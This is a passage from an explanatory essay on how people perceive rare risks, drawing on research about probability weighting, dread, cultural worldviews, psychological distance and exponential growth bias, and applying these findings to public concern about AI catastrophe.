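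The most common bid was $1.00, very close to the $1.02 that prospect theory predicts. That prediction combines the 4% weight with another of Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, 0.88, which describes how the pain of a loss grows with its size. The close match may be partly due to people's liking for round numbers.

But the second most common bid was zero, which the formula cannot produce because it gives every probability above zero a weight above zero. Hardly anyone bid near the average or near $0.40. When the chance of loss was around four in ten, people bid about the expected loss. They split into two groups only as the chance fell below one in ten.

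After questioning participants, McClelland and colleagues proposed that people first decide whether a small risk is worth thinking about. Those who dismiss it bid nothing. The others start from how bad the loss would be, then reduce their concern because it probably won't happen, but not by enough. So one person can ignore a small risk that another worries about too much.

In the 1979 version of prospect theory, people simplify a choice before they evaluate it, and may discard extremely unlikely outcomes as they do so. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", so they left their weighting curve undefined near zero. The smooth weighting formula in the 1992 version is easier to use, but it covers only people who have not already dismissed the risk.

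The two groups did not converge with practice. Over more than 100 draws, people who kept buying insurance at around $1.00 spent about $100 to avoid an expected loss of $40, and many of them went broke. Those who always bid zero typically lost $40 once and finished ahead. Concern also fell during long runs of white chips and rose after a red one, although everybody knew the contents of the bag had not changed. McClelland and colleagues found a similar two-peaked pattern when they asked people living near a landfill in Monterey Park, California, how dangerous it was, though they admit that nobody could prove the worried residents wrong.

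Other researchers have explained the zeros by a threshold, a probability below which people do not bother to protect themselves. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, the reverse of what they should do under standard economic theory. The paper discusses two explanations. One is a threshold, and the other is that each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a large loss seems less bad than its size suggests.

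Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show how a threshold could arise in an otherwise rational person. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. Suppose a homeowner believes that a landslide has at most a one-in-10,000 chance each year of destroying her $200,000 house. Her expected loss is at most $20 a year, so she may reasonably decide that the risk isn't worth an afternoon of research. She then buys no insurance, even if the price is low enough that she would have bought it had she known the facts.

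People may be less likely to dismiss a risk when its probability is disputed. In the high-stakes experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, fewer people refused to pay anything for protection when the chance of loss was ambiguous than when they knew it exactly, and those willing to pay would pay more. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are highly ambiguous, so these results count against the idea that people ignore the risk because experts disagree about how likely it is.

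### When fear crowds out probability

People who apply a threshold ignore probabilities below it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described nearly the opposite reaction in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. A one-in-a-million chance of something horrible can then cause almost as much concern as a one-in-a-thousand chance.

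His best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical risk of either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the median payments were $7 and $10. The 99-fold increase in probability therefore multiplied the median payment by 18 for the monetary loss but by only about 1.4 for the shock.

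Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar effect with pleasant outcomes. When both prizes were certain, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star. When each had only a 1% chance, most preferred the kiss. If people weighted probability the same way for every outcome, their preference should not have reversed. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weighting curve is flatter in the middle and steeper at the ends for outcomes that arouse feeling. *Risk as Feelings*, published the same year by Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), argued more broadly that emotion affects decisions under risk in ways that theories based on calculation miss.

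But people may be insensitive to the probability of a shock because a shock is not a number, rather than because it provokes emotion. *Valuing Money and Things* argues that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but nobody knows how to take 1% of a shock. If so, people should be insensitive to the probability of any outcome that is not a sum of money, including dull ones. This would apply to human extinction too, but more because of the arithmetic than because of emotion.

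Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) used real electric shocks in *A shocking experiment*. The probability weighting curve they estimated was similar to those others had found for losses of money, which counts against the claim that fear changes the curve. Their participants chose between different chances of shocks and did not have to say how much they would pay to avoid them. Asking people to price a shock may therefore cause some of the insensitivity to probability that Rottenstreich and Hsee observed.

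Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, tried to match side effects and money in value for each person. They asked 40 students how much extra they would pay for a drug without a given side effect, such as insomnia, memory loss or fever. Each student then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of side effects, and between pairs of gambles with the student's own prices in place of the side effects. The choices should have matched, but on average students reversed 46% of them. They picked the option with the better expected value 61% of the time for money and 49% of the time for side effects. Pachur and colleagues' models suggested that more students avoided the worse outcome and ignored the probabilities when choosing between drugs. In a later experiment, people also looked at the probabilities less when choosing between drugs than between gambles.

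This is better evidence for probability neglect than the hypothetical shocks, because it shows what information people used. But it still compares money with non-monetary outcomes, so it does not rule out the arithmetical explanation. The students also saw the side effects named. Probability neglect occurs only when people have the bad outcome in mind, and people asked an open question about the country's problems may not.

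### Where the predictions conflict

The five patterns appear under different conditions, which removes some of the apparent contradictions.

| Pattern | When it tends to appear | Likely reaction to a rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | People judge likelihood without statistics | Alarm if an example or story comes to mind, neglect if none does |
| Underweighting from experience | People learn by living with the hazard | Neglect until it happens, then a jump in concern |
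| Overweighting | People read a stated probability and consider it | Several times more concern than the probability implies |
| Threshold | The chance seems too small to be worth considering | No concern |
| Probability neglect | The outcome is frightening or hard to put a price on | Much the same concern whether the chance is 1% or 0.01% |

These accounts predict different reactions to the same news. If experts announce that the chance of a disaster has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, the weighting formula predicts that concern will fall by a factor of about five, from a weight of 4% to one of 0.8%. If people ignore risks below a threshold between the two figures, concern will fall to zero, while under probability neglect it will hardly change. McClelland and colleagues' participants all faced the same bag of chips, yet some dismissed the risk and others overpaid, so the circumstances alone do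 not predict how a given person will react. A theory that allows for both neglect and exaggeration can explain almost any result afterwards, so its supporters need to say in advance who will do which.

Attempts to predict people's insurance choices from their attitudes to risk have had little success so far. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured how 1,730 people weighted probabilities and felt about losses, then used the results to predict the same people's insurance choices. All seventeen models they tried, including prospect theory, predicted poorly, and many did worse than random guessing.

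The psychology of small probabilities cannot explain why voters in The Argument's poll who expected AI to cause human extinction still ranked other issues higher. These voters did not think the chance was tiny, so they had not rounded it down to zero.

### Flood insurance and near misses

Flood insurance sales offer evidence of how people react to rare events outside the laboratory. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher compared sales in American communities before and after large regional floods. The number of policies in affected communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its earlier level within about a decade.

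One flood should only slightly change an estimate of the long-run chance of flooding, particularly where decades of records exist. If homeowners had known and used those records, they would have had little reason to rush to buy insurance and even less to give it up later. Gallagher found that their behaviour fitted a model in which people learn from floods but forget the older ones or never knew about them. Bids in the chip experiment similarly rose after a red chip and drifted down during runs of white. However, the homeowners may have learned something from a flood, while the participants already knew what was in the bag.

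Insurance sales also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had not flooded but received the same television stations as places that had. This helps to rule out some other explanations, such as the rule that Americans who accept certain kinds of federal disaster aid must buy flood insurance, because people whose homes stayed dry did not need the aid. It also suggests that people can respond to a flood they did not experience themselves. This seems to conflict with Pachur's finding that people rely on deaths in their own social circle, but buying insurance and estimating a death toll are different tasks, and news of a flood in the next county may seem more relevant than national news.

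Experience of floods can mislead people about how large floods get, as well as how often they happen. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Tversky and Kahneman quote, found in 1962 that people managing property on flood plains did not think they had to worry about floods larger than the worst recent one. They had trouble imagining a flood unlike any that had occurred. A town can therefore prepare well for a repeat of its last disaster but ignore the possibility of a much larger one.

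In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how near misses, or disasters that almost happened, affect decisions. In one task, participants decided whether a rover on Mars should keep driving when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had already come through bad weather unharmed were more willing to drive on, although it had only been lucky. They seem to have taken its survival as evidence that driving was safe.

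Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later showed in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The experiments covered hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations, so it is a weaker guide to real behaviour than Gallagher's insurance records. But it challenges the simple idea that close calls make people more careful. When an AI system does something dangerous and nobody gets hurt, one person may conclude that the safeguards work and another that they nearly failed.

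### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Human extinction, unlike a flood, would leave no survivors to remember it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this can distort even careful estimates based on the historical record, because observers can only look back on a history that allowed them to exist.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic catastrophe in their past, and the catastrophe prevents intelligent life from appearing in 90% of cases. Then 500 planets suffer it, and 450 of those never have observers. Observers exist on the other 550 planets, but they find traces of the catastrophe in the rocks on only 50 of these, or 9%. If they take 9% as the true chance, they will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. In general, if the catastrophe has probability *P* and rules out observers with probability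 *Q*, the proportion of observers who find it in their past is *P*(1 − *Q*)/(1 − *PQ*). As *Q* approaches 1, that proportion approaches zero for any *P* below 1, so the past would look equally safe to observers however dangerous it had been. For disasters that kill many people but seldom everyone, *Q* is close to zero and the record is about as reliable as usual.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the supposed bias does not exist. For example, if some of the 1,000 planets are volcanically violent and others are quiet, most observers will live on quiet planets, and when they infer from their clean record that their own planet is quiet, they will usually be right. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point, in a different debate, with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of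 fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed himself being hit, but it would still be sensible for him to suspect that they missed on purpose.

These views lead to very different estimates of natural extinction risk. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction had been 1% per century, the probability of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Anyone who counts survival as evidence can therefore all but rule out a natural risk that high. Someone who takes the existence of observers as given cannot, because survivors would see a past without extinction whatever the risk had been. Philosophers have not agreed on how to reason from one's own existence, though the firing squad example makes it hard to believe that survivors can learn nothing from having survived.

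The dispute matters less for AI than for volcanoes or asteroids. No machine more capable than people existed in those 2,000 centuries, so even if Thomas is right, humanity's survival through them is very little evidence about what such a machine would do.

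## Why some hazards are dreaded and others are not

Cars kill far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet many people fear reactors more. Errors of memory and misjudged probabilities explain some of this, but people also seem to mean more by "risky" than "likely to kill". In the late 1970s, psychologists in Oregon began studying what else people mean by the word. In their approach, called the psychometric paradigm, people rate a hazard's qualities, such as how new or controllable it is, and researchers try to predict perceived risk from those ratings.

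### Thirty hazards on nine scales

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published the founding study in 1978, with 76 participants from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with the same 30 activities and technologies and almost the same instructions. Their participants were 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

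Participants first ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item twice as risky got a 20. A separate group did the same for benefits.

Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and whether personal skill can prevent harm. The other four covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

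The researchers averaged the ratings across participants to get a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. Many of the columns were similar. For example, hazards that scored high on dread also tended to score high on killing many people at once. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces columns that rise and fall together with a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors. Each scale has a "loading" on each factor, which is near 1 or −1 if the scale follows the factor closely and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

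Two factors explained 84% of the variation in the nine columns in 2013. One had loadings of 0.90 for dread, 0.85 for killing many people at once and −0.88 for personal control. The other had a loading of 0.98 for poor understanding among the people exposed, and high loadings for new and delayed risks. Researchers usually call these factors "dread risk" and "unknown risk", the names Slovic used in a widely read 1987 review. The grouping is not entirely stable, since lack of control belonged mainly to the unknown factor in 1978 and to the dread factor in 2013.

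The 84% measures how well two factors summarise the nine scales. The figure for how well they predict perceived risk was lower, at 60%. More dreaded hazards seemed riskier, but less known hazards seemed safer. The second finding contradicts the common summary that people fear whatever is new and mysterious. In the 1978 averages, too, perceived risk correlated at about 0.65 with both dread and the likelihood of death, but hardly at all with newness, voluntariness or control.

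The choice of hazards may partly explain this result. Everybody understands how handguns, smoking and police work are dangerous, but few people understand how food colouring might be, if it is dangerous at all. A list with more technologies that are both new and lethal might have given a different result.

### Nuclear power and the experts

Nuclear power was the extreme case in the early research, scoring at or near the worst end of every scale, according to *Rating the Risks*, an account of the Oregon group's studies. In the 2013 ratings, people regarded nuclear power and X-rays very differently, although both involve radiation.

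| Average rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut-level dread (7 = most) | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Kills many people at once (7 = most) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Mishap likely to be fatal (7 = certain) | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Personal control (7 = most) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Perceived risk of dying (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 |

By 2013 nuclear power had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor, but it still rated highest for dread. The samples were small and came from different populations, but it looks as though people can get used to a technology and still dread it.

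The Oregon group also compared how the public and experts judged risk. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, and members of a local service club ranked it eighth. Experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the public did, and judged X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier. The experts' judgements followed annual deaths so closely that the Oregon group concluded they treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. None of the nine scales helped to predict the experts' judgements. The public's judgements were only moderately related to annual deaths.

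Much of the disagreement over nuclear power was about how many people could die in a disastrous year. When asked to estimate that number, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the coming year. That is an expected loss of less than 0.002 deaths a year. Prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer, so the two sets of estimates are not quite comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

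The public disagreed with the experts about both values and facts. They gave weight to qualities such as dread, which a calculation of expected loss leaves out. They also expected far more deaths from an accident, a factual claim that could be wrong.

### Liking a technology and judging its risk

Dread is partly a feeling, and feelings may affect risk judgements more directly than the nine scales suggest. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people consult their overall like or dislike of a technology when they judge its dangers. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic, after the psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad. Dangerous technologies that survive are usually useful, since few people would put up with them otherwise. Yet people who rate a technology as more beneficial tend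 to rate it as less risky, which the affect heuristic would explain.

To test the idea, Finucane and colleagues asked more than 200 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each technology, and rated the technology again. The text on the benefits of nuclear power, for instance, said that it did not depend on imported oil or dwindling fossil fuels, and left out accidents and waste.

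Information about a technology's risks can change how people judge its benefits, and vice versa, which suggests that people do not judge the two separately. Among students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. But the study's texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, in 45% of cases, moved in the same direction in 23%, and otherwise did not change.

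In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points, and reading about high risks lowered perceived benefit by about one point. However, contrary to the affect heuristic, learning that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier.

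Information about benefits can change perceived risk, but it is less certain that feelings cause the change. Neither experiment measured whether the texts changed people's feelings about the technology and whether those feelings then changed the other rating. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". They may also reason that a useless technology would not be on the market if it were dangerous, which would explain why the low-benefit texts had no effect on perceived risk.

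People also tend to see everyday technologies as less risky when they see them as more beneficial. In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards. About half of the students worked under time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feeling. Among those with plenty of time, students who thought mobile phones more beneficial also tended to think them less risky, with a correlation of −0.44. Time pressure strengthened the link between perceived risk and benefit for 19 of the 23 hazards, but not for mobile phones, where the correlation was −0.36.

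Averages can hide the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In the 1978 and 2013 studies, different people rated risks and benefits, and the averages for the 30 hazards showed no clear relation between the two. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) reports a very strong inverse relation in the individual answers of 382 people who rated both.

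AI is now an everyday technology too. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people in Germany in which perceived risk and benefit were inversely related, and benefit counted for more than risk in people's overall opinion of AI. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work may therefore judge AI in general to be safer, even kinds that have little in common with the chatbot. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes it seem safer, because people who already think AI is safe are probably more willing to use it.

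Some people clearly do keep the two apart, such as the Quinnipiac respondents who feared for human survival but not for their daily lives.

### Where advanced AI falls

In theory, an AI that escapes human control has almost all the features that made nuclear power dreaded. It could kill very large numbers of people at once, the victims would not have chosen the risk, and no personal skill would protect them. The risk is also new, although newness predicted little in the 1978 data. The psychometric model therefore predicts that people will judge the risk to be high, mainly because of dread.

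Recent studies support parts of this prediction but don't test all of it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated short scenarios about the future of AI. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts thought the scenarios were more likely to come true, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

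The gap between experts and the public over AI resembles the old split over nuclear power. In that earlier work, the Oregon group could compare both groups' judgments with death statistics for 25 of its 30 hazards. Nobody has such statistics for an AI catastrophe, so the gap does not show which group is mistaken. The experts may know more about the technology, or they may like it more, and the affect heuristic gives no reason to think that specialists are immune to its influence.

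Brauner and colleagues measured likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, not dread or control, so their results can show that people find an AI scenario risky, but not that the factors in the model are the reason. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as a typical case of high novelty and low perceived control, but they take that description from earlier research. In their own analysis, they sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29%, and the largest, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 43%.

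Most surveys also ask about AI in general. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, was almost absent from the empirical ones. Researchers have therefore asked least about the kind of AI that best fits the dread profile.

The polls match the prediction for prompted concern but not for salience, to which the prediction may not apply. The psychometric method could hardly have revealed this difference, because it has people consider every hazard on a list. It therefore measures how they see a hazard once they are thinking about it, not how often they think about it.

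People do not always want more safety from the hazards they consider riskiest. In 2013, participants gave handguns the highest risk score of the 30 items, 77, but on average considered that risk about acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles, which scored 50, to be between five and eight times safer. In 1978, people wanted larger risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskier, but in 2013 that relation was weak and could have been due to chance. AI differs somewhat from handguns, since most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop.

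### What averages hide

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, whose work separated worry from perceived probability, has argued for decades that the psychometric model seems to explain more than it does because researchers average people's ratings before analyzing them. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, which a theory of risk perception ought to explain too.

A hypothetical example shows how much averaging ratings across people can strengthen the correlation between dread and risk. Suppose that only a fifth of the variation in each person's ratings of dread and of risk comes from a view of the hazards that everyone shares, and that the rest is personal and unrelated between the two scales. For a single person, the correlation between dread and risk would be 0.2, so dread would explain 4% of the variation in risk ratings. Averaging over 75 people nearly cancels out the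 personal part, so the correlation rises to about 0.95 and dread explains 90% of the variation, even though no individual's ratings have become more predictable.

Real ratings are less extreme than this, but the objection has held up. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found the dread and unknown factors in averaged ratings of 24 hazards, nine of them chosen to reflect present-day concerns, but individual answers gave only modest support for the two factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that their averages probably make people look more consistent than they are. Their participants differed a good deal about which hazards were riskiest, with an agreement score of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means everybody gives the same ranking.

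Averages are still the right data for explaining why Americans as a group dread reactors more than X-rays, but they do not explain why one person dreads reactors and her neighbour does not. Similarly, the model may help to explain why so many people are concerned about AI, but it is of little use for identifying which people are concerned.

### Worldviews and political sides

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why neighbours fear different hazards. According to their cultural theory of risk, people choose which dangers to fear in ways that defend the kind of society they prefer. Egalitarians distrust large companies, so they are quick to see danger in industrial technology. Individualists tend to dismiss the same dangers because taking them seriously would justify restrictions on markets, which they dislike.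 People who favour hierarchy trust the authorities to manage technology and worry more about disorder.

It is plausible that worldviews shape perceptions of risk, but worldviews measured by questionnaire usually explain only a small part of the difference in how risky people find things, often less than a tenth. This share can't fairly be compared with the 60% that the two factors explain, because the worldview figures generally come from individual answers, while the 60%, like many psychometric figures, comes from averages.

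Rafe and colleagues offer recent evidence for cultural theory. In their study, groups that were more concerned about AI also considered local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, more serious. They take this to support the theory's claim that worldviews shape fears across different subjects. It could equally mean that some people worry more about everything, or tend to choose the strongest answer in a survey. Cultural theory is supposed to explain why people fear some dangers instead of others, and a group that is more alarmed by both AI and speeding is not good evidence of that.

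Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, turned the theory into a psychological account called cultural cognition. He argues that people tend to accept the factual claims their own group accepts, because disagreeing with friends and allies can hurt them personally, while being wrong about a national risk hardly affects them. His best-known finding, from 2012, is that Americans with opposed worldviews were further apart on climate change when they were better at science and arithmetic. If the disagreement came from ignorance, they should have been closer together.

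Kahan's work on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, may be a better guide to public opinion on AI, because most people knew little about nanotechnology. In an experiment published in 2009, he and his colleagues found that people with opposed worldviews had similar opinions when they had read nothing on the subject, but their opinions diverged after they read the same balanced information. If the same happens with AI, telling the public more about its risks could divide people who now broadly agree.

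In the earlier surveys that Rafe and colleagues summarise, conservatives tend to be more concerned about AI. The simplest version of cultural theory predicts otherwise, because American egalitarians are mostly on the left and should be the most alarmed by a technology built by a few very large companies. Women, older people and those with less formal education also tend to be more concerned, though the finding on education is disputed. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw more risk.

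A defender of cultural theory could reply that conservatives fear for jobs, religion or traditional ways of life. That may be true, but a theory that can explain greater concern on either side predicts little. Kahan's account fits the present situation better, because the many Americans who side with neither party on AI may have no party position to defend. It also makes the falsifiable prediction that opinion will split if the parties take clearly opposed positions.

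### Trust in the people in charge

Most people cannot inspect a reactor or an AI system, so they have to judge the people who run it and the officials who supervise them. Biały and colleagues report that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI. For example, a patient may accept an AI diagnosis because she trusts the hospital. This helps explain why the same technology can seem acceptable in medicine and threatening in policing. A single set of dread and control ratings for "AI" would hide this difference.

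Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting autonomously, so distrust of people may also be a larger part of concern about AI than the singularity debate suggests. Proof that an AI does exactly what its owner wants would not reassure someone who fears misuse.

Showing that trust changes perceived risk is difficult because perceived risk can also change trust. A person who thinks a technology is dangerous has a reason to distrust the company selling it. A general liking for the technology could also produce both trust and low perceived risk. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that people who trusted an AI decision-support system more saw less risk in it, and that they tended to trust the system more if it seemed more human. Once trust was accounted for, a system that seemed more human also seemed slightly riskier, especially to people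 who knew more about the subject it advised on. These relations were small, and human-likeness on its own explained very little of the difference in perceived risk. But if trust does lower perceived risk, a company could make its product seem safer, without making it any safer, by giving it a more human manner.

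## Distance in time and the size of the loss

In The Argument's poll, most voters who expected AI to cause human extinction still ranked at least two other issues higher. The danger may have seemed distant to them, or it may be that nobody can fully grasp the loss of eight billion people. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, though mostly on topics other than AI.

### Distance and abstract thinking

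Psychological distance is how remote an event feels. According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out most fully in 2010, an event can feel remote because it is far off in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely. The theory predicts that people think about remote events more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year before the wedding, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel.

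If the theory is right, people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely or decades away should picture it only vaguely. Many researchers, particularly those studying climate change, have taken the further step of saying that people will therefore worry less about such risks.

Calderon and colleagues tested the theory's basic prediction on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In one of their four experiments, participants imagined doing everyday things in either the near or the distant future, and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". When Liberman and Trope ran this experiment in 1998, the two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. In the replication they differed by 0.08. People who imagined the distant future chose 9.4 abstract descriptions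 out of 19 on average, and the others chose 9.1.

The effect of distance in space was 0.04, down from 0.55 in the original study, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance made people think slightly less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction, but this result disappeared once Calderon and colleagues accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more flattering. Answers to check questions differed greatly between groups, so the participants had noticed the distances.

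Small samples may explain why so many earlier experiments supported the theory. Half of them had 70 participants or fewer, while an experiment needs about 4,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. In a small experiment, an effect that size reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates it, and journals tend to publish significant results. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports another set of replications, with 6,513 participants in total, in which 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies failed to replicate.

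*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory. It attributes the large replication's result to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, among other things, and presents a new study in which distance in time did make people think more abstractly. Some of these criticisms may be fair, but inattention is probably not the main problem, because the effect of time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues excluded the fifth of participants who had misunderstood the task. Time may have a small effect on abstraction, but that would not explain much about attention to AI.

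These experiments measured how abstractly people think, not how much they care, and people might care less about remote dangers for some other reason. Climate research addresses concern more directly. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes distance in terms of when and where an event occurs, to whom, and whether it occurs at all, and climate change can seem remote in all of these ways. In a British survey published in 2012, Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in poor, faraway countries were also more prepared to act.

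Campaigners have often tried to make climate change feel closer. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires on a long-distance trail in the western United States, notes that there is little evidence that this works on its own. Many of the supporting findings are only correlations, and the worry may come first. People who already worry about the climate may be quicker to see its effects in a local heatwave, which would make the danger feel closer to them.

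### Discounting a future loss

Someone can picture a future loss in full detail and still care less about it because it is in the future. Economists and psychologists call this time discounting. In the standard formula, a loss of size *L* that comes in *t* years counts today as *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. If *r* is 5%, a disaster that would count as 1,000 if it happened now counts as 823 if it happens four years from now, in 2030, and as 310 if it happens in 2050.

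At that rate, discounting cannot explain why a voter would rank petrol prices above extinction, because it still leaves nearly a third of an enormous loss. The rate would have to be much higher. In experiments with small sums of money, people often behave as if their rate were 30% or more, which would reduce the discounted value of the 2050 disaster from 310 to about 2.

People probably do not discount a catastrophe the way they discount twenty dollars. They usually discount losses less than gains, and they do not discount some losses at all. The economist George Loewenstein found in 1987 that students would pay more to avoid an electric shock due in a year, or even in ten years, than one due immediately. He thought the reason was dread, since a person who expects a shock next year has a year of waiting for it. This would apply to AI only if people spend time dreading it, and open-ended polls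 suggest that few do.

### Misjudging growth

People may also think a danger is further away than it is because they underestimate how fast it is approaching. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented index of pollution that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. A person who adds the latest increase of 93 every year gets 613.

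Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. Psychologists now call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that stories about AI that improves itself faster and faster feel unrealistic to people with no intuition for compounding, who then dismiss them. This is plausible, but the paper's experiment compared messages about different harms and did not test it. The argument also assumes that AI's abilities grow exponentially, which depends on how one measures them.

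One measure that has grown in roughly this way comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, then finds the length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) expected of this measure in April and May. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

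The public's median forecast was that AI would manage 3-hour tasks by the end of 2026. That is one doubling in a little over eight months, and at the same pace AI would manage 8-hour tasks around the end of 2027. But when the survey asked when AI would manage 8-hour tasks, the public's median answer was 2037. The experts' answers were also inconsistent, though less so. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which at a constant pace leads to 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median date was 2030.

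Either exponential growth bias or a considered belief that progress is about to slow down would produce answers like these, and the medians alone cannot show which it was. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, so the public's forecast for the end of the year was out of date after 18 days.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated that progress the most. The public also underestimated it, and AI experts were somewhat closer. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. Todd included his own forecasts, which also underestimated progress. The superforecasters' poor result suggests that skill at predicting elections and wars does little to prevent this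 kind of error.

### When people expect powerful AI

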